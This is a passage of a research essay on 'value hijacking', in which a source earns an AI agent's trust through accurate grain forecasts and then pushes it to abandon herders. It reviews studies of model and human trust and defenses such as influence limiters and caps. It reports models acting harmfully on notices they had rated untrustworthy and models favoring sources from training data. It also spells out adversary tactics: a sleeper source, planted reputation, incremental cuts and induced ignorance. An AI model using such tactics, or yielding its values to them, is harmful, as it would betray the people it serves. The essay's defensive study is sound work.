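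In *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?*, Bronder (2026) found mixed results with a much more capable model, Claude Opus 5. Bronder asked the model for the color code assigned to an item and planted a false code in the conversation. The model could decline to answer. It never adopted the false code when an earlier assistant message had asserted it, but it did in 14 of 24 trials when the code was in a record that a tool appeared to have retrieved. Labeling the record as unchecked made no clear difference (15 of 24). In a later version, Bronder told the model in advance to inspect two records, and it then adopted a false code from ordinary text in all 60 trials.

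The model's trust in the records was partly reasonable, because the task pointed it to them and gave it nothing better to rely on. When Bronder gave it a reliable way to check the code, it used the check in all 144 conversations and adopted none of the 96 false codes. This is reassuring for questions about wheat prices, but less so for whether herders matter, which the agent may have no reliable way to check.

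A model may act on a source's claims even when it recognizes that the source is untrustworthy. In Kanaan, Lee and colleagues' *Beyond Belief* (2026), five models rated the credibility of false notices and then received a user's request to act on them, for instance by making a payment. Depending on the model, they took the harmful action for 27% to 99% of the notices they had just rated as untrustworthy. The models may have been obeying the user more than trusting the notice. Still, an experiment that only asks an agent whether it believes an adviser could miss a change in the agent's behavior. Asking also affects the result, since the models took harmful actions 15 percentage points more often, on average, without being asked for a rating first.

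### Reputations learned in training

An agent can trust a source for its reputation without having observed its track record. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, gave 12 models pairs of news stories, research papers or product offers that had the same content but named different sources. Several models strongly preferred some sources over others, and these models mostly preferred the same ones. In a test with real articles, the source often influenced the choice more than the content did, and instructions to disregard the source had little effect.

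Some of these preferences were sensible. Models chose a paper labeled as coming from the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time when it was about health, but only 19% when it was about computer vision. This is evidence that models can limit their trust in a source to particular subjects, as Guan's experiment with river forecasters also suggested.

Other preferences were easy to exploit. A model recognizes a source by its name, web address or social media handle, and Khan and colleagues warn that an attacker could imitate these. Recognition was also inconsistent. GPT-4.1-Nano preferred the Associated Press's fact-checking service 80% of the time under its full name, but only 53% of the time under its handle, @apfactcheck. An impostor that has never made an accurate statement might therefore get more trust by using a convincing name than the real organization gets when it posts under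 an unfamiliar handle.

In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) found that models' preferences for certain sites can lead to worse choices for users. They had 12 models search the web for products, hotels and research papers, and compared pairs of results in which one met one more of the user's requirements than the other. When a model picked just one of the two, it typically chose the worse result 68% of the time if that result came from a preferred site and the better one came from a site it avoided. With the sites reversed, it chose the worse result only 2% of the time. Putting a preferred site's name on the same content was enough to make models choose it more often.

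Song and colleagues also trained a model on examples in which the better item came more often from one source, and the model learned to favor that source. In effect, the source had built a track record in the training data. A sleeper source could try to do the same by publishing accurate material where developers are likely to collect it. The agent would then trust the source from the start but couldn't trace that trust to particular answers, which would make the trust hard to reconsider after a betrayal.

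### Whether models notice a source's motives

Evidence about motive could distinguish an honest expert from a patient adversary when correct answers can't. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, tested whether models use it. They compared models with a formula from psychology in which a speaker chooses what to recommend according to

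joint reward = λ × (listener's gain) + (1 − λ) × (speaker's gain)

Here λ is the speaker's benevolence, from 0 for a purely selfish speaker to 1 for a purely generous one. A sensible listener considers why the speaker made the recommendation. If λ is near 0 and the speaker earns a large commission, the recommendation is weak evidence that the product is good.

Wu and colleagues gave models short, simple stories in which a stranger, a friend or someone else recommended a product and stood to earn a stated amount. They asked each model how trustworthy the speaker was, how attractive the payment was and how good the product seemed, then compared the last answer with what the formula predicts from the first two. The correlation was 0.91 for GPT-4o. It was lower for models trained to reason at length, at 0.71 for OpenAI's o1 and 0.33 for DeepSeek-R1.

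The match almost disappeared with 300 real sponsored segments from YouTube videos. Across three models and several ways of asking, the correlation was never above 0.19. Reminding the models to consider the channel's intentions and incentives raised it to at most 0.31. Real advertisements contain product details that the formula leaves out, so some of the gap may exist because the models reasonably considered those details. But the models did worse on longer segments, which suggests that they overlooked the channel's motive when there was more other content.

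These models are from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may do better. The grain agent also has a harder task than they did, because its adviser doesn't disclose its interest in cheap grain, while a sponsored segment usually reveals that someone is paying.

### A test of trust carried from facts to values

None of these experiments tests a source that builds a record on facts and then makes a claim about values, so they don't measure how far a good factual record can change a model's values. Guan's river forecasters had records but made only factual claims. Kim and Flanigan's experts endorsed moral answers, but the models saw no record of those experts being right about anything.

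The missing experiment could use the grain reserve. A model would run the reserve for eighteen weeks, buying grain on the adviser's forecasts and dividing it among towns, farms and herders. All eighteen forecasts would be correct in half of the runs, and only nine in the other half. In week nineteen the adviser would say either that the herders' interests do not matter or that the herders have a full season's grain in storage. The second is a claim of fact, and the researchers would word it so that the model found both claims equally unlikely beforehand. They would then record whether the model cut the herders' share. The results might look like these invented figures.

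| Share of runs in which the model cuts the herders' grain | 9 of 18 forecasts correct | 18 of 18 forecasts correct |
|---|---|---|
| After the factual claim | 30% | 70% |
| After the value claim | 30% | 40% |

In this example, the better record adds 40 percentage points to the effect of the factual claim and 10 to the effect of the value claim, so about a quarter of the trust carries over from facts to values. Without the runs with a poor record, a researcher would see that 40% of agents abandoned the herders after a trusted adviser spoke, and might attribute all of this to the adviser's record. But 30% abandoned them even when the adviser had a poor record, perhaps because, like Guo and colleagues' models, they move toward whatever anyone says. Reliably detecting a difference between 30% and 40% would take about 350 runs in each group, far more than the ten Chen used.

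The model must also be unsure of the moral question at the start. If its training has made it certain that everyone's hunger matters, no track record will change its view, and we will learn nothing from the experiment about questions on which it is less sure. The adviser must have no authority over the model, because otherwise the model may take the claim as an order and cut the herders' share without changing its values.

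The change also has to last to count as value hijacking. After the adviser has gone, the researchers could give the model its own notes from the first nineteen weeks and ask it to divide something else, such as blankets. If the herders get a full share, the adviser changed one decision about grain. If they get none, the change has spread to how the model treats them in general.

The definition's last condition is that the agent would reject the change if it knew how the source had made it. This is easier to test on a program than on a person, because researchers can save the conversation at week eighteen and reopen it later. They can then tell that earlier version of the agent what the adviser was about to do and why, and ask whether it would accept the result.

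Another version would replace the bold claim with ten suggestions, each cutting the herders' share by a fifth. Some agents would see all the earlier suggestions alongside the latest one, and others would see only the latest. If the agents who see the full list stop accepting suggestions sooner, seeing the sequence protects them. If both groups accept all ten, the agents either missed the pattern or noticed it and trusted the adviser anyway. The researchers could find out which by asking a fresh copy of the model to review the list.

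## How people respond to moral advice from a trusted adviser

Psychologists have tested how people respond to moral advice from other people and from AI systems. In *The moral authority of ChatGPT*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) showed people advice from ChatGPT, then asked them about a dilemma in which sacrificing one person would save several others. ChatGPT's advice was inconsistent, but people's judgments moved toward whichever advice they saw, even when they knew a chatbot had written it. According to Scimex's *Could ChatGPT influence our moral judgements?*, 80% of them said the advice had not influenced them. Some may have been right, since advice can shift a group's answers without moving most of its members, but Krügel and colleagues conclude that people underestimate the effect.

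### Convinced by reasons or deferring to the adviser

Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, ran three studies to find out why AI moral advice influences people. People may find the reasons convincing, or they may simply defer to the adviser. Nobody can observe the difference directly, so the researchers looked for two signs of deference. If people defer because they trust the adviser, a more trustworthy adviser should influence them more. If the recommendation alone influences them, removing the reasons should make no difference.

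In the first study, 189 people in Britain read six everyday dilemmas. In one, someone has agreed to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200 and then finds that it would sell for $300 online. Some participants read four sentences of advice favoring the selfish option, and others read advice favoring the generous one. GPT-4o wrote all the advice, but some participants believed the author was Frederick Shields, a philosopher with a PhD. Participants then used a 100-point scale to mark what should be done. Those who read selfish advice answered about 13 points closer to the selfish end than those who read generous advice, and the supposed author made no clear difference to their answers. Yet participants rated Shields as more reliable than ChatGPT (58 versus 51 out of 100). They rated him as more trustworthy only when the advice was generous.

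The second study, with 490 people, varied the adviser's track record. Participants judged a dilemma and then tried out a system called AdviceAI, asking it two questions of their own and reading its answer to a third. AdviceAI gave some participants useful answers, but Landes and colleagues had instructed it to be useless to the rest. When one participant asked about teammates who weren't doing their share, it recommended daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plant. Participants then saw what looked like AdviceAI's advice on the original dilemma and judged the dilemma again. This advice came from the first study, so it was equally sensible for both groups.

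Halfway through, participants rated the useful adviser at 38 and the useless one at −33, on a scale from −50 to 50, but the useless adviser influenced their answers just as much. The study's published coefficients imply that selfish advice from either adviser shifted answers by 17.6 points. Generous advice shifted them by about 6 points when it came from the useful adviser and 11 when it came from the useless one, a difference that could be due to chance.

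The study could also have been too small to detect an effect of the adviser's history. The gap between the effects of selfish and generous advice was 23.8 points for the useful adviser and 29.1 for the useless one. Based on the 95% interval, a good history could have widened that gap by at most about 5 points. It could therefore have added modestly to AdviceAI's influence, but it can't account for most of it.

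If the same were true of the grain reserve, the adviser would have gained little from its eighteen weeks of forecasting, because a stranger with a sensible-sounding paragraph would have done about as well. But AdviceAI's history was only three answers in one sitting, and participants judged them by how helpful they sounded, whereas the grain agent checks forecasts against prices. One sensible answer also raised the useless adviser's rating from −33 to about 1. Such a quick recovery would make an on-off attack easier.

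The third study tested reasons. All 663 participants had a useful adviser, which then recommended the selfish option in one of three ways:

- with the good reasons from the earlier studies
- with no reasons, only a neutral restatement of the dilemma to make the advice equally long
- with absurd reasons, such as that laptops become sentient and feel underappreciated if their owners sell them too cheaply

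The bare recommendation moved answers about 7 points toward the selfish option. The average shift for the bare and well-reasoned versions was 8.4 points, which implies a shift of about 10 with good reasons, but the study could not distinguish this from the effect of the bare recommendation. The absurd reasons backfired, moving answers about 7 points toward the generous option. People who had read good reasons were more inclined to say that the reasons had made them rethink, although their answers had not moved measurably further.

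Landes and colleagues conclude that people check each piece of advice for obvious faults and, if it "seems good enough", defer to it by moving toward what it recommends. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl reached a compatible result in *Justification optional* (2026), an experiment with 1,269 people. Participants accepted advice that came with reasons no more readily than advice that came without them, whether they thought the adviser was a chatbot or a human moral adviser.

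These findings weaken the proposal that sources should offer reasons instead of verdicts, because many of these participants seem to have checked only that nothing was obviously wrong.

### When an explanation makes a difference

Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, report the opposite result, that an AI's explanations greatly increased its influence. They adapted Solomon Asch's classic conformity experiments, in which people hear others give a wrong answer before giving their own. Their 165 participants answered 18 dilemmas about sacrificing some people to save others. A control group answered alone, and a second group joined a video call with six people who were secretly working for the researchers and all gave the same answers. The other two groups heard an "AI", which was actually a researcher playing recordings of a robotic voice. One of these groups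 heard only its answers, and the other also heard a sentence or two of ethical justification for each. On 12 of the dilemmas, the scripted answers went against what most people consider right.

On the study's measure, where a lower score means more conformity, the AI with explanations scored 1.23 and the AI without them scored 1.56. The human group scored 1.12, which was not significantly different from the AI with explanations.

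But the measure is hard to interpret. According to the article, the baseline came from the control group, whose answers the script was supposed to contradict. If the scores were distances from the control group's answers, a low score would mean that people had resisted the AI. The conclusion makes sense only if the scores were distances from the scripted answers. Interviews with some participants support this reading. One who heard explanations had considered an act categorically wrong until the AI called the situation ambiguous. Another, who heard answers without explanations, described the AI as a "soulless machine".

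The participants also wrote their answers on individual forms. In the human group, 56% of spoken answers differed from the written ones, compared with 2.6% in the group that heard the AI's explanations. Group pressure apparently changed what people said more than what they thought. Venerina and colleagues suggest that an AI's explanations may change attitudes more deeply and for longer, but they didn't retest anyone later.

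Length may be part of the reason explanations mattered in this experiment and not in the other two. Landes and colleagues padded the bare recommendation to four sentences, while the AI in the Moscow experiment gave only its answer. The content of the answers may matter more. Advice to sell a laptop for a higher price needs no explanation, since anyone can guess the reason. Twelve answers that most people find morally wrong look like a malfunction, and some participants did say that the AI needed more training. A brief justification could make the same answers look carefully considered.

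Nobody has tested this explanation, but it fits the idea that people look for obvious faults and otherwise defer. If it is correct, the grain adviser would need to give a reason for claiming that the herders' interests do not matter, but might not need to give one for proposing to cut their share by a fifth. A hostile adviser would then gain more from giving reasons than from building a reputation, but only for claims that would otherwise put the listener off.

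### Which advisers people say they trust

In *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, Myers and Everett (2025) measured trust in advisers instead of changes in judgment. Their first two studies had 1,008 and 1,030 participants. One dilemma asked whether to smother a crying baby so that soldiers would not find and kill the people hiding with it. Participants trusted an AI less than a human who gave the same advice. They also trusted advisers less for giving utilitarian advice, which endorsed killing for the greater good, even after the researchers accounted for whether participants agreed with it.

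Participants' agreement with the advice predicted their trust in the adviser more strongly than either the adviser's principles or whether the adviser was human. But even when participants agreed with an AI, they expected to agree with it less often in future than with a human.

Two smaller studies, with 189 and 377 participants, compared advisers by their answers to several versions of one dilemma. In the larger study's dilemma, a gunman will blow up a building unless an employee kills a colleague chosen at random. One adviser always rejected the killing and another always approved it. A third approved it only when it would save about 1,000 people instead of 5, and a fourth only when the employee was a woman. Participants most trusted the adviser who always rejected the killing and least trusted the one whose answer depended on the employee's sex. The adviser whose answer depended on the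 number of lives, which is surely relevant, was not clearly trusted more than the one who always approved.

A hostile adviser who wants to be trusted should therefore be consistent and should not openly sacrifice anyone for the greater good. That makes it harder to argue for starving the herders on the grounds that they are few. But based on the second study, an argument for favoring people close by may be more acceptable. One of the study's dilemmas was whether to give money to an effective charity abroad or toward a guide dog for a child at the donor's son's school. Across this and a similar dilemma, about two-thirds of participants favored helping the person close by, and they trusted advisers who agreed. The grain adviser could describe the townspeople as the reserve's own community and the herders as outsiders.

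These are only ratings, though, and Everett also worked on the studies in which people changed their judgments just as much in response to advisers they rated lower. People who distrust a utilitarian adviser may still follow utilitarian advice.

### Whether accuracy earns authority over norms

The clearest evidence that a source who is accurate about facts can gain authority on other matters comes from children. In *Young children's selective learning of rule games from reliable and unreliable models*, Rakoczy, Warneken and Tomasello (2009) introduced 23 four-year-olds and 16 five-year-olds to two hand puppets, a cow and an elephant. One puppet named familiar objects correctly and drew with a working pen, while the other got the names wrong and tried to draw with a visibly broken pen.

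The puppets then disagreed about the rules of a new game called "baffing", in which players toss a disc with an apple on one side and a banana on the other. One puppet said that a player may make music only after an apple, and the other said only after a banana. The children mostly played by the reliable puppet's rule and said that this puppet had played correctly. They also objected when a puppet broke that rule, with remarks such as "No! It does not go like this!" Sixteen of the four-year-olds protested at least once against the unreliable puppet, and six against the reliable one. Among the five-year-olds, ten protested against the unreliable puppet and three against the reliable one.

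The children had therefore gone from trusting the puppet about what things are called to trusting it about how one ought to play. That resembles the step from wheat to herders, but the experimenter had told the children that baffing was an existing game and that only one side of the disc wins. They could reasonably treat the game's rule as a fact that a well-informed puppet would know, like the name of an object, whereas no such convention settles whether herders count. The study also compared a puppet that was always right with one that was always wrong, so the children may have been avoiding the inaccurate puppet more than following the accurate one.

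Rakoczy and colleagues note that children shouldn't extend this trust to everything, since a reliable person's taste in food isn't more correct than anyone else's. They also cite evidence that young children prefer adults' opinions on adult matters and other children's on childish ones. The puppet games can't show whether children are similarly selective about whose moral claims they trust.

Age can also give a speaker this authority. In a later study, *Bigger knows better*, Rakoczy, Hamann and colleagues (2010) found that children from age three preferred to learn game rules from adults rather than from other children, and treated the adult's way of playing as the correct one. A senior title might give the grain adviser the same benefit before he or she has made any forecasts.

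*Inducing feelings of ignorance makes people more receptive to expert (economist) opinion* (Meyers, Turpin and colleagues, 2020) found that adults gave expertise surprisingly little weight. In the first of its five studies, 204 Americans rated statements about economic policy, saw how 100 people had supposedly answered, and rated the statements again. Some participants believed the 100 people were professional economists, and others believed they were members of the public. On whether trade with China makes most Americans better off, the economists' supposed answers moved the average rating by 0.17 on a five-point scale and the public's moved it by 0.11, a difference that could easily be due to chance. More than half the participants said they trusted economists on such questions, but that trust did not predict how much their ratings changed.

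The article calls these "normative beliefs", but the statement about trade is mostly a factual claim, so the study doesn't measure influence over values. It is more useful as a warning against inferring influence from stated trust, since a reputation for expertise had little effect even on a subject where it should have mattered.

In the later studies, researchers got people to give expertise more weight by first asking them to explain step by step how something works, which usually shows people how little they know. Afterward, participants moved further toward the economists' opinion than toward the public's, even when what they had explained was unrelated to the economic question.

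Recognizing one's ignorance is sensible and should make people listen to real experts, but it could also make them more receptive to false ones. For example, the grain adviser could ask the agent to explain exactly how grain futures work, let it struggle, and then raise the subject of the herders.

### Agreement that looks like skill

Marks, Copland and colleagues (2019), in *Epistemic spillovers*, studied trust that passes in the other direction, from values to facts. Participants learned about four sources by watching them answer questions about politics and about whether colored shapes were "blaps", a category that the researchers had made up and assigned at random. The sources were programs that participants believed to be people. Two agreed with the participant on 80% of political questions and two on 20%. Within each pair, one source classified 80% of the shapes correctly and the other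 50%.

Participants then rated how good each source was at identifying blaps and chose whose answers to see on new shapes, believing their bonus depended on their performance. The table shows the results for the 97 people in the first experiment.

| Source | Rated skill at blaps (out of 100) | Share of choices | Changed answer when the source disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like-minded, 80% accurate | 75 | 33% | 62% |
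| Like-minded, 50% accurate | 69 | 30% | 57% |
| Opposed, 80% accurate | 63 | 24% | 58% |
| Opposed, 50% accurate | 56 | 13% | 42% |

People rated a politically like-minded source that was guessing as more skilled than a political opponent who was usually right. Political agreement raised a source's skill rating by 12 or 13 points, while real skill raised it by only 6 or 7. Each participant had seen each source answer 20 questions about shapes, with feedback on every answer. Laplace's rule gives a reliability of 77% for 16 correct answers out of 20 and 50% for 10 out of 20, a gap of 27 points. The skill ratings aren't probabilities, so the comparison is rough, but participants seem to have made little use of a record about as long as the grain adviser's.

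A second experiment with 101 people produced similar ratings, although the preference for consulting the like-minded guesser over the accurate opponent was no longer statistically clear. Both experiments kept only participants who could reliably say which sources resembled them and dropped more than a third of those who started. People who pay less attention to politics might show a weaker effect.

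Marks and colleagues also checked whether accuracy about blaps made a source seem more politically like-minded, which is closer to what the grain adviser needs. Overall, it did not. In the first experiment, participants rated accurate like-minded sources as slightly more similar to themselves than less accurate ones (81 against 77). They rated accurate opponents as slightly less similar than less accurate ones (29 against 33), though that difference could be chance.

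A hostile adviser might therefore do better to start with values. It could spend the first few weeks agreeing with the agent that the herders deserve a full share, which requires no skill at forecasting, and the agent might then overestimate how much the adviser knows about grain. The agent's trust would help the adviser most in telling a factual lie, such as that the herders have already stored enough for winter. It is unclear whether the agent would still trust the adviser if it tried to change the agent's mind about what the herders deserve, because the two would then disagree.

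### What nobody has measured

None of these experiments lasted long enough to resemble the grain case. AdviceAI's history with each participant was only three answers, and the blap sources' was 40, half of them about politics. A person who has relied on the same adviser every Monday for years may have stopped looking for faults in its advice, and may like the adviser or depend on it for a living. Any of these could make a track record matter more than it did in the laboratory. But familiarity could also help the person notice when the adviser says something out of character.

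The experiments also don't show whether the changes last, and value hijacking requires lasting changes. Landes and colleagues suspect the effects they observed may be short-lived, because people were responding to superficial features of the advice. They contrast this with Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in which short conversations with ChatGPT reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 20%, and the reduction lasted at least two months. Those conversations were about facts, and no comparable follow-up exists for the moral dilemmas.

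Researchers could run a version of the grain reserve experiment proposed for language models with people instead. Participants would receive forecasts for several months before the moral advice, and researchers would take a second measurement some months after it. A study as noisy as the second AdviceAI study would need nearly 4,000 people to detect a 5-point effect of the adviser's record as reliably as psychologists usually require.

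Keeping participants in the experiment would be difficult. Many people with a bad forecaster would stop consulting it, and those who stayed would be unusually trusting, which could hide the effect of a good record. The researchers could pay everyone to continue, but that would make the experiment less realistic, because outside the laboratory people can leave an adviser who is often wrong. Ethics also limit the experiment, because complete success would mean hijacking the participants' values. The researchers would therefore have to use questions on which a lasting change of view would do little harm, and people may defer most casually on those questions.

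## Calibrating trust and capping a source's influence

*Trust calibration* means giving a source as much weight as its actual reliability on the question at hand warrants. If an agent is 95% confident in each piece of a source's advice, and 95 out of 100 pieces turn out to be right, its trust is well calibrated on average, but that average doesn't show which five pieces were wrong.

Suppose 95 of the 100 pieces of advice concern purchases of 10 tonnes of grain and the other five concern purchases of 1,000 tonnes. An honest adviser's mistakes fall at random, so about 5% of the 5,950 tonnes, or 298 tonnes, will depend on bad advice. A sleeper source can be right about every small purchase and wrong about every large one, in which case the agent would measure the same 95% accuracy, but 5,000 tonnes would depend on bad advice.

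The sleeper's reliability on large purchases is zero, but even an agent that sorts its records by size can't learn this before the first large purchase. The agent therefore needs some protection that works even when its estimate of the source is wrong.

### Replacing one's own reasons or adding to them

The agent's own judgment is one possible protection. Under *preemptionism*, which the philosopher Linda Zagzebski defends for human authorities, people should replace their own reasons with an authority's view, while under *total evidence* views they should add it to those reasons. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, applies both to AI systems and favors a total evidence view.

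The case for replacing the agent's judgment with an adviser's rests on their track records. Suppose the agent alone is right about wheat prices 70% of the time, the adviser is right 95% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. When they disagree, the adviser is right 89% of the time. If the agent followed its own judgment in a random fifth of these disagreements instead of always deferring, its accuracy would fall from 95% to 90%.

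A careful agent wouldn't choose at random, though. Olsson's formula is a way of adding because it combines the source's reliability with the agent's earlier belief. The table compares the two rules for a claim asserted by a source with an estimated reliability of 95%.

| Agent's own belief in the claim | After replacing | After adding |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 95% |
| 20% | 95% | 83% |
| 1% | 95% | 16% |
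| 0.1% | 95% | 2% |

Adding limits a sleeper source's influence better whenever the agent has evidence against the claim. The two rules give the same result when the agent has no view of its own, which is when agents defer most. Adding also keeps the agent in practice. Lange worries that experts who always defer to AI will lose the skill to check it, and an agent that stopped making its own forecasts in week one might have nothing to check a lie against in week nineteen. The drawback is that the agent must keep forecasting prices every week, even though the adviser forecasts them better.

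Lange's own rule is closer to replacing than the term "total evidence" suggests. Users should defer by default, and should withhold or reconsider deference in four cases:

- The claim lies outside the domain in which the system has proved reliable.
- There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable authority disagrees.
- The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly didn't consider.

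The domain condition would block the claim about the herders, since nobody has tested the adviser on moral questions. But a lie about wheat would meet all four conditions unless the agent had consulted another forecaster or had evidence of its own. The list also doesn't mention the source's interests. Lange describes freedom from social and economic pressure as part of the appeal of AI authorities, but a grain trader's program may well serve the trader. Lange does set a high bar for deferring at all, and expects few current AI systems to meet it.

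### The influence limiter

Neither rule limits how much harm a source can do in total. *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* (Resnick and Sami, 2008) describes a method that does. It is meant for websites that recommend films or articles from users' ratings, where an attacker can open many accounts and praise its own products. People could also buy high ratings on the news site Digg through a side market.

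Their *influence limiter* gives each source a reputation, which works like a credit balance:

1. A new source starts with a credit of c/n. Here c is the total damage the agent will accept, and n is the number of false identities it wants to guard against.
2. Before using a source's advice, the agent works out the most harm it could do, and scales down its effect until that harm is no greater than the source's credit.
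3. Once the outcome is known, the agent compares its error with the error it would have made without the source. It adds any improvement to the credit and subtracts any damage.

Resnick and Sami state this rule in words. One way to put it into numbers is to measure error as the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the price rises and 0 if it falls:

new forecast = (1 − β) × old forecast + β × advised forecast

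new credit = old credit + (old forecast − outcome)² − (new forecast − outcome)²

The weight β equals the source's credit, up to a maximum of 1. Following the source completely can raise the squared error by at most 1, and going a fraction β of the way can raise it by at most β, so the credit never falls below zero.

Suppose c is 1 and n is 10, so the adviser starts with a credit of 0.1. The agent thinks a price rise is 50% likely and the adviser says 90%. The agent moves a tenth of the way, to 54%. If the price rises, the squared error is 0.46², or 0.2116, instead of 0.25. The adviser has reduced the error by 0.0384, so its credit grows to 0.1384. If the price falls, the error is 0.2916, and the credit drops to 0.0584.

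If the same forecast is right every week, the adviser has full influence after eight weeks. By week eighteen its credit is about 3.44, and it can start lying. Each time it persuades the agent that a price rise is impossible and the price rises anyway, the error grows by 0.75, so its credit is enough for four such lies at full influence.

The guarantee still holds because it limits *net* damage. Over its whole career, the adviser can add at most 0.1 to the total error the agent would have made without it, and ten false identities together can add at most 1. A sleeper source can therefore do no more harm than the good it has already done plus its starting credit. Resnick and Sami add that honesty is the best strategy for a source that wants as much influence as possible, though a sleeper source is also honest until it has enough influence to use.

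These totals measure forecasting error but ignore how much grain each forecast affects. If the first eighteen forecasts each concerned 10 tonnes and the nineteenth concerns 1,000, the adviser can do far more harm with the last forecast than it did good with the others. The agent could fix this by multiplying each error by the tonnes at stake. The adviser's credit would then be 34.4, and its β on a 1,000-tonne purchase would be only 0.034. Even if it declared a price rise impossible, it could move the agent's forecast only from 50% to 48.3%. But an honest expert with the same record would have just as little influence in the week when the agent most needed help.

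Because the limiter restricts newcomers, it discards some good information from each honest source. Resnick and Sami show that the amount grows with the logarithm of n/c. In the wheat example, guarding against 1,000 false identities instead of 10 lowers the starting credit to 0.001, and an honest adviser then needs 22 correct forecasts instead of eight to gain full influence. Another hundredfold increase in n would add about 14 more.

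Resnick and Sami prove that any system with the same guarantee must, in the worst case, discard information from each genuine source, and that the amount discarded also grows with log(n/c). A system can't distinguish an informed source from random noise until it has many of the source's ratings, so it has to restrict both. If the number of false identities were unlimited, it would have to ignore every source.

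The guarantee covers only the immediate effect of each piece of advice. A rating can also do harm later by changing how the system interprets other people's ratings, and Resnick and Sami leave that problem open.

### Protecting people with different tastes

The influence limiter scores sources by the reactions of a single user, or of a group that receives identical recommendations. Townspeople and herders may want different things from the same source. If 900 townspeople rate a merchant's grain −0.5 because it makes poor bread, and 100 herders rate it +0.8 because it makes good fodder, the average is −0.37. A system using this average would steer the herders away from a merchant who serves them well.

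Paul Christiano had worked on this problem before his debate with Wei Dai. *Provably manipulation-resistant reputation systems* (Christiano, 2016) models a user who repeatedly gets the chance to deal with a resource, such as a merchant. Each time, the user accepts or refuses, and receives a payoff between −1 and 1 if they accept. The protocol measures the value of each deal by that user's payoff, so it doesn't require users to agree about which merchants are good.

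An earlier version, Christiano's *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (2014), gives the mechanism in detail. For each pair of parties, the protocol keeps a number P between 0 and 1, the probability that it lets them deal with each other. Every P starts at 1. After each round, a learning algorithm studies the payoffs so far and chooses two further numbers for each pair, a "cut" C and a "join" J. The update is

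new P = P − C × P + J × (1 − P)

When P is 0.8, C is 0.25 and J is 0.05, the new P is 0.8 − 0.2 + 0.01 = 0.61. The algorithm separates groups of users and merchants when payoffs are bad and joins them when payoffs are good.

Christiano compares the total payoff of any group H that follows the protocol with OPT(H), what its members would have received by dealing only with each other. In the case of merchants, H includes the merchants who suit those users. The guarantee is

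payoff of H ≥ OPT(H) − O(ρ × ∛(N × T²))

N is the number of participants, T the number of rounds and ρ the largest possible payoff. O means "at most a constant multiple of". The guarantee holds for every such group at once, so the herders and their merchants can be one group and the townspeople and their merchants another. It holds even if most participants are malicious and work together.

The total loss per honest participant is proportional to k^(2/3)/α, where k is the number of rounds per participant and α is the honest share. Ignoring the constant and setting ρ to 1, a half-honest community loses 0.2 per round per honest participant when k is 1,000, and 0.02 when k is a million. If only a tenth are honest, the loss per round at 1,000 rounds is 1, which equals the best possible payoff, so the guarantee is worthless until participants have completed more rounds. Christiano estimated that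 a useful guarantee in one setting might take tens of thousands of interactions per user, which better bounds could reduce to hundreds.

Each malicious participant does limited damage, but the 2014 bound on that damage is too loose to deter someone who can easily create participants. Christiano suggests that newcomers could pay a deposit large enough to cover the harm they might do. The protocol also relies on honest users to report their payoffs truthfully, although they could gain by understating them.

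This approach has an advantage in the grain reserve case. If the herders are users and report their own payoffs, their hunger counts as a loss whatever the agent has come to believe about them. But someone must first decide that the herders' payoffs count, and the adviser disputes that they do.

### What the guarantees need

Both methods need a measured outcome and a fixed standard for judging it. The claim "The herders' interests do not matter" has no outcome that everyone can observe. Without a score, the influence limiter deducts nothing from the adviser's credit, however many such claims the adviser makes.

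The agent could instead deduct the worst-case loss from a source's credit immediately and restore it only when an outcome shows that the advice was good. Moral claims would then use up credit permanently. But each correct wheat forecast adds another 0.24 to the established adviser's credit, so the adviser could make a moral claim at full strength, which uses 1, about every five weeks.

The changing standard causes more trouble. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 10% chance that it will call a year in which the herders get nothing a success, and the adviser, which now has full influence, says 90%. During the year the adviser persuades the agent that herders don't count, and the agent does call the year a success. The squared error is 0.01 instead of 0.81, so the adviser earns 0.80, more than three times what it earns for a wheat forecast. The limiter gives the adviser a larger reward for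 persuading the agent of something the agent thought it was unlikely to accept.

Christiano's guarantee has the same weakness, because it uses the same payoffs to measure both what a group received and what it could have received. If an adviser changes what users value, both measurements change. The guarantee still holds, but it no longer protects the values the users started with. Judging by the original values would avoid this, but it would also penalize an adviser who had improved them.

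### Limits that don't need a score

An influence cap doesn't depend on a source's record, so it works even when nobody can score the advice. For example, the reserve could rule that no source may move any group's weight more than 3 percentage points from the value recorded in week eighteen. A hostile adviser could then lower the herders only from 33.3% to 30.3%, leaving them 91% of their weight. The cap has to be measured from that recorded value, because if it were measured from the previous week's weight, the adviser could take another 3 points every week and exclude the herders within twelve weeks. It also has to cover all sources together, because otherwise an adviser with a dozen false identities could exclude them in one week.

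A cap limits good advice as much as bad. If the agent had always given the herders no weight, an honest adviser could raise their weight only to 3%. A cap set as a fraction of the current weight would be even worse, because the herders' weight would stay at zero.

It isn't obvious that a partial cap is better than either full deference or none. Let x be the size of the change the agent allows, from 0 to 1. Suppose the adviser is honest with probability 0.91 and gives sound advice worth x, but is otherwise an adversary who does harm of 20x. The expected value is 0.91x − 1.8x, which is negative for any x above zero, so the agent should allow no change. If the harm were only 5x, the expected value would be positive and the agent should allow the whole change.

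A partial cap makes sense when large changes do disproportionate harm. Losing a tenth of their grain would leave the herders hungry, but losing all of it could kill them. If the cap lets through a fraction x of the proposed change and the harm is 20x², the expected value is 0.91x − 1.8x². This is highest when x is about 0.25, but nobody knows the real figures for moral advice.

Delay gives the agent time to learn about the adviser's motives. If there is a 3% chance each week that someone will reveal the trader's plan to buy the herders' grain, a 26-week wait gives the agent a 55% chance of finding out before it acts. But if the advice is sound, herders whom the agent had wrongly ignored would go hungry for another half year. The agent could delay only changes that exclude someone. However, when the grain supply is fixed, including a new group also takes food from the others, and a hostile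 adviser could invent a group that it controls.

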